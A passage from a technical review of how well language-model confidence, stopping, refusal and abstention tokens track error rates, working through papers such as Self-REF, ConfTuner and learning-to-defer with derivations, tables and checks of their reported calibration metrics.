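All of the correlations are positive, so the model has some ability to predict when a pause will help, but they are weak. Without a discount, one ranking accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other at the first decision and 2.5% at the second (the squared correlations). The correlations are statistically significant, but even a tiny correlation would be with an evaluation set of 59.8 million tokens.

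These figures may understate how well the model follows its training objective. The loss depends on the value of all the remaining steps, while the correlations cover only the next one. A model might sensibly wait because the second pause will help, even if the first won't. Training also has less influence on the later decisions, because their slopes include the probability of reaching them. If the model waits at the first step only 10% of the time, the slope for the second decision is multiplied by 0.1.

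The rank correlations that Galashov and colleagues describe as calibration metrics can't test calibration, because they depend only on the order of the probabilities and not on their size. Suppose a pause would improve three predictions by 0, 5 and 10 percentage points. Don't-know probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3% would give a correlation of 1, and so would 30%, 60% and 90%, but the two sets couldn't both match the same frequencies.

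The correlations also compare the don't-know probability with improvement, not with error. A prediction that stays at 50% and one that stays at 0.3% both show zero improvement, although their error rates differ by almost 50 percentage points. The paper reports no reliability diagram or expected calibration error for the don't-know output, so it remains unknown whether the output's probability matches either the error rate or the share of pauses that help.

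### Good stopping decisions without calibration

Recent studies of related models mostly judge stopping rules by how much accuracy they preserve for a given amount of computing. Popescu and colleagues tested Ouro, a family of language models that run the same layers up to four times and have a learned stopping gate. Simple rules, such as stopping once the leading answer's probability is high enough, often matched or beat learned gates. A learned stopping probability may therefore add little information beyond the answer probabilities.

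Such comparisons can depend on how researchers choose the threshold. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) compared Ouro's gate with a classifier trained to predict whether the model's answer would change in later loops. The thresholds for both had to keep the estimated accuracy loss within one percentage point on development data. On 8,517 test questions, the gate saved 2.2 percentage points more of the computing budget than the classifier. Under a stricter rule that also limited the upper bound of the estimated loss, the classifier saved 5.3 points more than the gate. These savings are estimates, because the model ran all four loops on every question.

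The classifier also learned to predict whether an answer is stable, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. On Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations that was not in its training data, the classifier stopped early on most questions and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, measured calibration, but in image classifiers. These networks can answer after some of their layers or continue to the next exit. The researchers define stopping as correct if the current answer is right or if no later exit would get it right. They call an image "futile" if every exit gets it wrong. A calibrated confidence score should be low on such an image, which makes the network continue needlessly, while a good stopping score should be high.

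They trained a small additional network to predict the correct stopping decision and compared it with ordinary recalibration. The table shows results for one network, MSDNet, on images from 100 classes. AUROC here measures how well a method separates cases where stopping is correct from those where it isn't.

| Version | Accuracy at 25% of full computing | ECE | AUROC for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
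| Original | 71.4% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Recalibrated | 71.9% | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Trained to predict stopping | 73.3% | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The version trained to predict stopping made the best use of limited computing, even though its ECE was more than seven times that of the recalibrated version. Kubaty and colleagues also deliberately made the recalibrated network overconfident by multiplying its temperature by 0.3. This worsened its ECE but gave it a better trade-off between accuracy and computing.

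## Tokens trained on records of the model's own right and wrong answers

Developers can have a model answer training questions, grade its answers, and train it to predict the grades with a special token. This design gives the strongest reason to expect calibration, because the token's ideal probability is the error rate. For example, if the training data has an "unconfident" token after every wrong answer, and 40% of a certain type of answer are wrong, the average log loss is lowest when the model gives the token a 40% probability after answers of that type, because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

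The match depends on three conditions:

- The labels describe the same model that people later use or test. A token trained on a weaker model's mistakes would predict too many errors.
- The training data keep right and wrong answers in the proportions in which the model produced them.
- The test questions resemble the training questions.

Training has to stop before the model memorizes the labels. If each training question has one answer with one label, the training loss is lowest when the token's probability is 0% or 100% on every question. The model can reach that loss by memorizing the labels, without its probabilities being accurate on new questions.

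The same objective can work well when training doesn't change the model's answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model Qwen3-14B answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then fitted a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict whether each answer was correct, using the model's hidden state just before the answer. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

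The probe's ECE was 0.014 on another set of factual questions, but 0.078 on a third set and 0.075 on SimpleQA. The model got only 6.6% of the SimpleQA answers right, so assigning 7% confidence to every answer would have been better calibrated.

### How Self-REF works

Self-REF is the method that Chuang and colleagues used to train their "confident" and "unconfident" tokens. It has four steps:

1. The original model answers each training question. If it answers B and B is right, the training example consists of the question, "B" and "confident". If C is right, the example still contains "B", but with "unconfident" after it.
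2. The developers can drop some of the wrong answers.
3. They fine-tune the model on these examples. The loss skips the text of wrong answers, so the model learns to follow a wrong B with "unconfident" without learning to answer B. On the other examples it learns both the right answer and the "confident" token.
4. At test time, the "confident" token's share of the two tokens' combined probability serves as the confidence score.

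### Dropping wrong answers

The second step causes a mismatch between the model's confidence and its error rate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 similar answers, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. If the developers keep only half of the wrong ones, the training data contain 600 right answers and 200 wrong ones. The confidence that best fits these data is 600/800 = 0.75, although the model is right only 60% of the time.

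Random dropping changes the odds of being right, c/(1 − c), by the same factor for every type of answer. If the developers keep a share r of the wrong answers,

true odds = r × stated odds

which means that the corrected confidence is

rc / (rc + 1 − c)

For c = 0.75 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.375/0.625 = 0.60. The table shows the effect of r = 0.5 on other answers.

| True chance of being right | Ideal confidence score after training |
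|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 18% |

The order of the scores stays the same, so a test that measures only how well the scores rank answers won't detect the problem.

Chuang and colleagues present r as a setting to tune, but according to their appendix they dropped wrong answers only for Mistral-7B, and only on OpenbookQA (elementary science) and MedQA (medical exams). If they started from the full question sets, they kept about 50% of the wrong answers on MedQA and 40% on OpenbookQA, based on the training set sizes and ratios of right to wrong answers in the appendix. This would have raised the share of right answers in the training data from 51% to 67% on MedQA and from 47% to 69% on OpenbookQA.

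A model that learned these altered proportions would be overconfident by about 16 points on MedQA if its accuracy stayed the same. Chuang and colleagues report an ECE of only 0.037 there, so either fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy considerably or something else offset the change.

The training data for Llama-3-8B kept the natural proportions of the model's right and wrong answers, but the training and test questions may have differed in difficulty. On MedQA, the training data contained 2.74 right answers for every wrong one, an accuracy of 73%, while the larger Llama-3-70B scored only 62% on the test questions.

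### Fine-tuning changes the answers

The labels mark the original model's answers as right or wrong, but users see the fine-tuned model's answers. Chuang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the model new facts. If so, some of its answers must have changed.

Suppose the original model got 60% of a certain type of question right, and the fine-tuned model gets 70% right. If the confidence token still reflects the old success rate, it is underconfident by 10 points. This can happen where the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because its confidence then depends on how often similar answers were right in the training data. A model that could identify each wrong answer would avoid this problem, because an answer such as Lyon for the capital of France is wrong whichever model gives it.

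Developers can correct for this by having the fine-tuned model answer new questions, grading those answers, and rescaling its confidence scores to match how often it was right. They can also freeze the model and train only a small classifier on its hidden states, as Xi and colleagues did.

### Self-REF's calibration scores

Chuang and colleagues compared Self-REF with four other confidence scores. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. "Questions routed" is the share of questions that the system had to send to Llama-3-70B to match that model's accuracy.

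| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Questions routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.217 | 0.333 | 7.383 | 100% |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it is confident | 0.466 | 0.397 | 10.281 | 100% |
| Answer probability, original model | 0.347 | 0.418 | 1.733 | 100% |
| Answer probability, fine-tuned model | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.602 | 90% |
| Self-REF | 0.040 | 0.320 | 11.534 | 39% |

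Self-REF has the lowest ECE but also the highest log loss, and its Brier score is much worse than that of the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities. On the other three question sets, the answer probabilities also have better Brier scores and log losses, but Self-REF has the lower ECE on two of them.

Self-REF's advantage in ECE did not hold for Mistral-7B. Its ECE on MMLU was 0.369, compared with 0.173 for fine-tuned answer probabilities, and it was also higher on the other three datasets.

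How confidence scores rank often depends on how they are compared. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes conflicting results from earlier comparisons of stated confidence and token probabilities. It reports that which score looks better can depend on the measurement used, even when the answers are the same.

### A limit on the Brier score

Some of the ECE and Brier scores in Self-REF's results are inconsistent if both have their usual meaning. As before, the expected Brier score for answers at confidence c, of which a share μ is right, is

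(c − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The second term is at most 0.25, when μ = 0.5. The gap between c and μ is at most 1, so its square is never larger than the gap itself. Averaging over all answers gives

Brier score ≤ 0.25 + true calibration error

The true calibration error here is the average gap between c and μ, calculated without bins. A Brier score of 0.320 therefore means the true calibration error is at least 0.070. The table applies this bound to Self-REF with Llama-3-8B.

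| Question set | Brier score | Lowest possible true calibration error | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.320 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.254 | 0.004 | 0.090 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| MedQA | 0.278 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

On MMLU and GSM8K, the reported ECE is lower than the true calibration error could be. Several baselines have the same problem. The original model's answer probabilities on MedQA have a Brier score of 0.736, which requires a calibration error of at least 0.486, but their reported ECE is 0.108.

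One possible explanation is that calibration errors cancelled out within the bins. Suppose half the answers in a wide bin have 30% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have 70% confidence and are right 30% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so its measured gap is zero, even though confidence is off by 40 points in each half.

Cancellation can't explain the GSM8K result if the researchers used the common choice of ten equal-width bins. Inside such a bin, the standard deviation is at most 0.05 for confidence and 0.5 for the outcome, so it is at most 0.55 for their difference. The Brier score therefore can't exceed the ECE plus 0.55². On GSM8K that sum is 0.32, well below the reported Brier score of 0.400. The reported MMLU scores are possible with ten bins, but only if nearly all the errors fall in an unlikely pattern.

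The researchers may instead have defined a metric differently. They cite Brier's original paper, where the scale runs from 0 to 2. Halving Self-REF's Brier scores would bring them all within the limit, but the baseline's halved score on MedQA, 0.368, would still be slightly above its limit of 0.358. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of bins or the formulas for the metrics, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

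One clue is that Self-REF's reported log loss on MMLU, 11.534, equals its Brier score of 0.320 multiplied by 36.044, which is the log loss that the Python library scikit-learn gives a completely confident mistake. A wrong answer at 100% confidence has an infinite log loss, so software usually replaces 0 and 1 with values very slightly inside that range. The widely used library's function `sklearn.metrics.log_loss` sets the size of this adjustment to the machine epsilon of the number format, which is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision.

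These two figures would result if every confidence score were 0 or 1 and 32% of the scores were wrong. For example, 18% of all answers could be wrong with a score of 1, and 14% right with a score of 0. Average confidence would then exceed accuracy by four points, which would give the reported ECE of 0.040 if all the answers were in one bin. An ordinary ECE, which puts scores of 0 and 1 in separate bins, would be 0.32. The researchers may have treated the token the model produced as a score of 0 or 1 instead of using its probability, but they don't name their software, and the match could be a coincidence.

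### What the routing results show

In Self-REF's best result, routing 39% of MMLU questions to the larger model was enough to match that model, compared with 90% when using fine-tuned answer probabilities. This is evidence of resolution, not calibration, because only the order of the scores affected which questions were routed. The researchers set each routing threshold to select a certain share of questions, such as the 40% with the lowest scores. The outcome also depends on which questions the larger model gets right.

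In another test, Chuang and colleagues removed the correct option from half of the questions, leaving only wrong answers. Self-REF's scores distinguished these questions from the unchanged ones better than the other scores did, although its training had included no such questions.

The scores were less useful on questions from a different dataset than the one used in training. When Llama-3-8B learned the tokens on OpenbookQA, it had to route about 70% of MMLU questions to the larger model to match that model's performance. Mistral-7B had to route 75% after training on OpenbookQA, compared with 70% after training on MMLU.

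An overall calibration score could also hide overconfidence in some subjects and underconfidence in others. The researchers found that wrong answers marked "confident" were especially common in computer science and conceptual physics, while right answers marked "unconfident" were common in European history and biology.

### Refusal tokens record a different event

A token can resemble those of Self-REF and still have no connection with the error rate. In *Refusal Tokens* (December 2024), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to begin each reply with [refuse] or [respond]. The label depends on whether the training reply is a refusal, and nobody marks the model's own answers as right or wrong. The ideal probability of [refuse] is therefore the share of refusals among the training replies to similar requests.

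This share depends on how the developers assemble the data. One of their training sets contained about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 examples of similar-looking requests that the model should answer. If the model couldn't tell the two groups apart, the ideal probability of [refuse] would be 91%. Another set, on questions about recent events, had about 2,000 of each, so the ideal probability would be 50%. Neither figure depends on how often the model would answer wrongly. Some of the refusals also concern illegal acts, which the model is trained to refuse for reasons other than a lack of knowledge.

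Users can control refusals with these tokens by choosing a threshold. The model refuses when the probability of [refuse] is above it. In one example, the model is asked when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, it replies that H. G. Wells wrote the book, which counts as a refusal to accept the question. With a high threshold, it says that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

Jain and colleagues use "calibrate refusals" in their paper's subtitle to mean adjusting how often the model refuses. They acknowledge that the token's probability may not be perfectly calibrated, so they test a range of thresholds and measure how often the model refuses correctly and incorrectly.

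### ConfTuner trains the model to name a number

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, also train on the model's own right and wrong answers, but their models state a number after the answer, such as "Confidence: 80%". The possible numbers run from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 9 in some versions. If the model gives number i a probability of qᵢ, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

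Σ qᵢ(y − i/N)²

where N is the highest number. This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its number from the distribution. For an answer with a true chance η of being right, the expected loss works out to

η(1 − η) + Σ qᵢ(i/N − η)²

The first term is fixed, so the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to η.

For an answer that is right 67% of the time, the ideal model gives the token "67" a probability of 100%. The number 67 is calibrated, but the token's 100% probability is not an estimate of accuracy. A model that put 67% on "100" and 33% on "0" would also state 67 on average, but its expected loss would be 0.44, twice the ideal model's 0.22. Self-REF uses log loss with only "right" and "wrong" as labels, so the ideal model there would split its probability 67/33 between the two tokens.

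Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested them on HotpotQA and four other question sets. HotpotQA questions usually require combining several facts. AUROC is again the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before and after | Average ECE, before and after | Average AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
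| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Calibration improved in all three models after training with a proper loss, but Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.421, even on the type of question it had trained on.

The results also depended on the type of training question. Training Llama on maths problems from GSM8K instead lowered its ECE from 0.128 to 0.075 on GSM8K but raised it from 0.041 to 0.231 on HotpotQA.

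Training changed the answers as well as the confidence. Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues also froze Llama and trained only a linear classifier on its last hidden state. The classifier's average ECE was 0.131, compared with 0.108 for ConfTuner, so keeping the answers fixed made calibration slightly worse in this test.

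Stating the confidence after the answer also helped. Llama's average ECE was 0.177 when it had to give the number first.

### An outside test of ConfTuner

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner on its own TriviaQA answers. In a single training run, the model's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.048 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.125 on average across three other sets of factual questions.

ConfTuner trains only the final confidence number, which can become inconsistent with the model's reasoning as a result. About 22% of responses also mentioned a confidence level during the reasoning. In 28% of these, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% before training.

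Xi and colleagues also tried more detailed labels. They sampled 20 answers to each training question and trained a base version of Qwen3-14B to state the share that was right. This gave an ECE of 0.093 on TriviaQA and 0.227 on the other sets. Replacing these labels with their probe's estimates reduced the ECE to 0.024 and 0.113, even though the sampled shares measured the model's success on the training questions more accurately.

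Their explanation is that the probe's estimates depend only on information in the hidden state, so the model can learn the pattern and apply it to new questions. The sampled shares also include differences between questions that the hidden state doesn't capture, and the model can only memorize those differences.

The loss function could be another reason. Suppose the model can't distinguish two equally large groups of questions, and its sampled answers are all wrong in one and all right in the other. Log loss on the number tokens would train it to output "0" half the time and "100" the other half. ConfTuner's loss would favour "50", the calibrated answer for both groups.

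## Tokens trained as a decision to answer or abstain

Developers can also reward a model for deciding well when to answer. The ideal probability of abstaining is then 0% or 100%, as with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, even though the error rate can be anywhere in between.

### Rewards that favour all or nothing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the chance of being right is q and the model abstains with probability a, its expected reward is

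(1 − a) × (q − c(1 − q))

The second factor, the value of answering, is positive when q is above c/(1 + c). This is Kalai and colleagues' threshold written in terms of the penalty c. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%.

The expected reward is linear in a, so it is highest at one end, a = 0 or a = 1. Log loss and the Brier score are curved, so their lowest point can be at 40% or 60%.

Suppose c = 1 and there are four equally common kinds of question, which the model would answer correctly 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the time. The ideal policy answers the first two kinds and abstains on the others. Its abstention rate is therefore 50%, the same as the error rate it would have if it had to answer every question. On individual questions, though, the abstention probability differs from the error rate by 10 points for the 90% and 10% kinds and by 40 points for the other two.

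### A penalty for drifting from the original model

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty, a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the two models, keeps the ideal abstention probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Let a₀ be the reference model's abstention probability and V the value of answering. If the model has only one candidate answer, setting the slope of the penalized reward to zero gives

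ln(a / (1 − a)) = ln(a₀ / (1 − a₀)) − V/β

The table shows the resulting abstention probabilities for c = 1.

| Forced-answer error rate | No drift penalty | a₀ = 10%, β = 0.1 | a₀ = 10%, β = 1 | a₀ = 50%, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | under 0.1% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 40% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 45% | 11.9% | 60% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.7% | 19.8% | 83% |

With a drift penalty, the abstention probability rises smoothly with the error rate, but how fast it rises depends on the reference model and β. In the last column it stays within seven percentage points of the error rate, but this is a coincidence of the settings. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the same a₀ and β would give an abstention probability of 77% where the error rate is 40%.

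Developers often choose a small β, which brings back the all-or-nothing pattern. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used 0.04. With that value, the rewards in the table and a₀ = 10%, the ideal abstention probability rises from below 0.1% at an error rate of 40% to 94% at an error rate of 60%.

### A "reject" class with a fixed payoff

Classifiers can have an extra "reject" class, which competes with the ordinary classes in one softmax just as an abstention token competes with answer tokens. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and a rejection v, and that developers train the classifier with the loss

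−ln p(correct class) − v ln p(reject)

The weights in this loss add up to 1 + v, so the average loss is lowest when the reject class has probability v/(1 + v) on every question and a class that is right with probability η has probability η/(1 + v). For v = 0.6, these probabilities are as follows.

| Chance that the top class is right | Probability of the top class | Probability of "reject" | Decision |
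|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 37.5% | Answer |
| 65% | 41% | 37.5% | Answer |
| 55% | 34% | 37.5% | Reject |
| 30% | 19% | 37.5% | Reject |

Every decision is correct, because rejecting is the better choice exactly when the top class has less than a 60% chance of being right. But the reject probability is 37.5% whether the error rate is 10% or 70%. Only the class probabilities vary with the error rate, and dividing them by 62.5% gives their true values.

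### Deferring to an expert

A fixed payoff works like an expert whose accuracy is known in advance, as Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) note in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*. In learning to defer, the extra class hands the question to an expert, such as a doctor, whose accuracy varies by case. The loss that Mozannar and Sontag proposed for this in 2020 has the form above, except that v is 1 on training examples the expert got right and 0 on the others.

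If the expert is right with probability r on a given kind of question, the ideal deferral probability is r/(1 + r). To estimate the expert's accuracy, developers have to reverse this formula:

estimated accuracy = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer))

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, prove that this estimate is above 1, and so isn't a valid probability, whenever the deferral probability is above ½. At a deferral probability of 90%, for example, the formula puts the expert's accuracy at 900%. Softmax allows deferral probabilities above ½. In their example, the expert is always right and the classifier can't tell two classes apart. The ideal output is [¼, ¼, ½], with ½ for deferral, but most people would expect a deferral probability close to 1, and a trained network may well produce one.

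In a test on small photographs in ten classes, a simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest. The estimated accuracy was above 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. Capping the estimates at 1 still left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.58%.

The deferral probability was a worse estimate of the expert's accuracy when the expert was good. For an expert who was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three, the ECE was 37.15%, close to what the formula predicts. The ideal deferral probability is ½ where the expert is always right, which is 50 points too low, and about 9% where the expert guesses, which is only one point too low. The average gap is therefore about 35 points.

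The classifier can still defer on the right cases, because the loss leads to the best decisions if training minimizes it.

To fix this, Verma and Nalisnick give deferral its own yes-or-no probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the deferral logit, and train it on whether the expert was right. The ideal value of this probability is the expert's accuracy, as with a confidence token trained on correctness labels. This change reduced the ECE in the first test from 7.58% to 3.01%.

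The same distortion could affect a language model with an abstention token. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain every question with its correct answer, plus a second copy of each question the original model got wrong, answered "I don't know". If the original model's error rate is e, the abstention probability that best fits these data is e/(1 + e). That is 29% where the model is wrong 40% of the time, and it cannot exceed 50%.

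*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) shows that an error in one expert's deferral probability also distorts the accuracy estimates for the others. Each expert's accuracy is estimated by dividing its deferral probability by what remains after subtracting all the experts' deferral probabilities from 1. Two experts who are each right half the time should get 25% each, and 25% divided by the remaining 50% gives the correct accuracy. If training gives one of them 40% instead, the estimates become 114% for that expert and 71% for the other, whose deferral probability was still correct.

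### Is softmax to blame?

Cao and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the loss's symmetry. A symmetric loss treats all its outputs interchangeably, but the quantities to estimate aren't interchangeable, because the class probabilities must add up to 1 while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1. They prove that any symmetric loss used in Mozannar and Sontag's construction gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy that has no upper limit. Capping the estimate at 1 still leaves it overconfident.

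This includes the standard one-vs-all loss, which gives each class its own yes-or-no probability. By this account, Verma and Nalisnick's version works because it treats the deferral output differently from the classes.

To show that softmax can work, Cao and colleagues built an asymmetric version. The class probabilities come from an ordinary softmax that leaves deferral out. The deferral probability is

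exp(z_defer) / (sum of all exponentials − largest class exponential)

This stays between 0 and 1, and it exceeds every class probability exactly when deferral has the highest logit. With class logits of 0 and 0 and a deferral logit of 3, the classes get 50% each and deferral gets 95%, much closer to the intuitive answer for a perfect expert.

The table shows the ECE of the estimated expert accuracy in four of their tests. In the two tests on photographs in 100 classes, the simulated expert guesses on the remaining classes. The other two tests use answers from real people.

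| Test | Symmetric softmax | Symmetric one-vs-all | Verma and Nalisnick | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes, expert 94% right on 40 | 9.2% | 9.4% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| 100 classes, expert 75% right on 60 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Hate speech | 4.0% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Noisy photographs | 22.9% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 8.1% |

The asymmetric softmax has the lowest error in all four tests, so softmax itself doesn't prevent low error. It is less clear that symmetry is the problem, because in three of the tests, switching from symmetric softmax to symmetric one-vs-all removed 49% to 60% of the error, and then making one-vs-all asymmetric reduced the error little further.

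### An "uncertain" marker in the reasoning

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write an "uncertain" marker while it reasons. The marker consists of several ordinary tokens, so it has no single token probability. The model still gives an answer, which makes its errors easy to count.

| | With marker | Without marker |
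|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.5 | 5 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −2 |

The rewards imply a threshold for using the marker, which Guo and colleagues don't calculate. If the chance of being right is q and the marker doesn't change the answer, the expected reward is 3.5q with the marker and 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2 without it. The marker gives the higher expected reward when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. A model that maximized expected reward would therefore use the marker whenever its error rate was above about 43%, whether that rate was 44% or 99%.

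An earlier version of the rewards gave only 1 point for a right answer with the marker and took away 1 for a wrong answer without it. By the same calculation, its threshold is q = 20%. On 1,100 held-out questions, the model trained with these rewards used the marker in 40.0% of responses, while the model trained with the final rewards used it in 57.5%. The two models' error rates were almost the same, at 51.3% and 53.4%, so how often the marker appears depends on the rewards as well as on how often the model is wrong.

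Guo and colleagues report several figures for how many wrong answers the system catches. The marker alone appeared with 76.0% of wrong answers in one evaluation and 72.9% in another, but a comparison with other methods lists 88.3% for it. The full pipeline, in which a classifier uses the model's hidden states to decide whether to look up documents, caught a similar share, 88.2% (576 of 653 wrong answers). Only about 499 of the 653 carried the marker. The paper describes the classifier as a filter on marked responses, so it is unclear how the pipeline could catch more than that.

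In the evaluation with 72.9%, answers with the marker were wrong 67% of the time and answers without it 34% of the time. The first rate is above 43% and the second is below it, as expected. This is consistent with the threshold but doesn't show that the model applied it to each question.

The paper also gives results for separate question sets. The last two columns below are calculated from its counts of right and wrong answers with and without the marker.

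| Question set | Error rate | Responses with marker | Error rate with marker | Error rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 44.0% | 44.2% | 71% | 22% |
| Natural Questions | 59.2% | 56.6% | 70% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | 72.2% | 70.8% | 83% | 45% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 74.4% | 59.8% | 93% | 47% |
| MuSiQue | 93.4% | 94.6% | 94% | 81% |

On four of the five sets, the share of responses with the marker is within three points of the error rate. This doesn't show that the marker is calibrated, because the rewards aren't designed to make the two match, and they matched by coincidence under the ideal policy in the example with four kinds of question. On MuSiQue, the few answers without the marker were still wrong 81% of the time, and an ideal model would have marked almost all of them.

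### Confidence as a number, with a quadratic reward

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to finish its answer with a confidence p between 0 and 1. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

This is another form of the Brier score, and it is highest at p = q. Its maximum, q², rises with q, so the reward also favours answers that are more likely to be right. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a calibrated number if the reward is a proper score. As with ConfTuner, this calibrates the number the model writes, not the probabilities of its digit tokens.

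| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 86.9% | 40.3% |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Log loss | 4.987 | 0.498 |

The ECE of 0.383 before training must be too low if all these figures describe the same answers. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training. The improvement was therefore probably larger than reported. The paper also gives two different ECEs after training, 0.036 and 0.133, from evaluations with the same accuracy.

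The trained model was underconfident on TriviaQA, where its average confidence was about 48% and its accuracy was 68%. It was overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA, where its average confidence was about 44% and its accuracy was 28%. Pooling scores across question sets partly hides these opposite errors.

### Do open models obey a stated scoring rule?

The reward can also be given in the prompt, without special training. In Moon's tests, abstention rates depended much more on whether the prompt included a line offering "I abstain" as a reply than on the stated threshold. Without that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, although a stricter rule should raise it.

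Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at five thresholds. A model that follows the rule with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right would never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. On average, the models did this on 13.5% of questions, and the worst model did it on 40.1%.

At a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, all 12 models scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. These low scores may reflect poor estimates of the chance of being right rather than poor decisions given that chance. To test the decisions separately, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9.

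On Moon's measure of this switch, a model scores 1 if it follows the rule exactly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The average score was 0.037. Some of the models may have relied on their own judgement of the answer instead of the stated probability, which would also lower the score. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. Yet raising the threshold changed how often they abstained on their own answers by only about three percentage points.

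Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule, using prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model learned to answer when a recalibrated estimate of its chance of being right was above the threshold.

| Threshold in the prompt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The model should have answered most often at 0.3, but it answered less than at 0.5. Training on four thresholds fixed the order, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. The learned behaviour was fragile in both cases. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, the share answered at 0.75 rose to about 93%. A token probability that changes this much with an instruction about length can't be a reliable estimate of the error rate. The failure may be specific to this model, since the same training on Qwen2.5-7B beat always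 abstaining at the untrained threshold of 0.75.

### Learned abstention against a calibrated threshold

Developers can estimate the model's chance of being right and apply the threshold in ordinary software instead of training the model to make the decision. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one scored −τ and abstaining scored 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above τ.

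They trained four variants with reinforcement learning, three times each, on thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested at 0.65 and 0.85. For the baseline filter, they asked the original model whether its answer was true, calibrated the resulting probability on 500 other questions, and released the answer if the calibrated probability was above the threshold τ. They also trained a separate copy of the model, the selector, on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer was right. They calibrated the selector's probabilities and applied the threshold in the same way.

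| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA questions answered | Errors among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.1412 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.2786 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | +0.0091 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.0225 |
| Calibrated filter | +0.0242 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.0308 |
| Calibrated selector | +0.0425 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.0120 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

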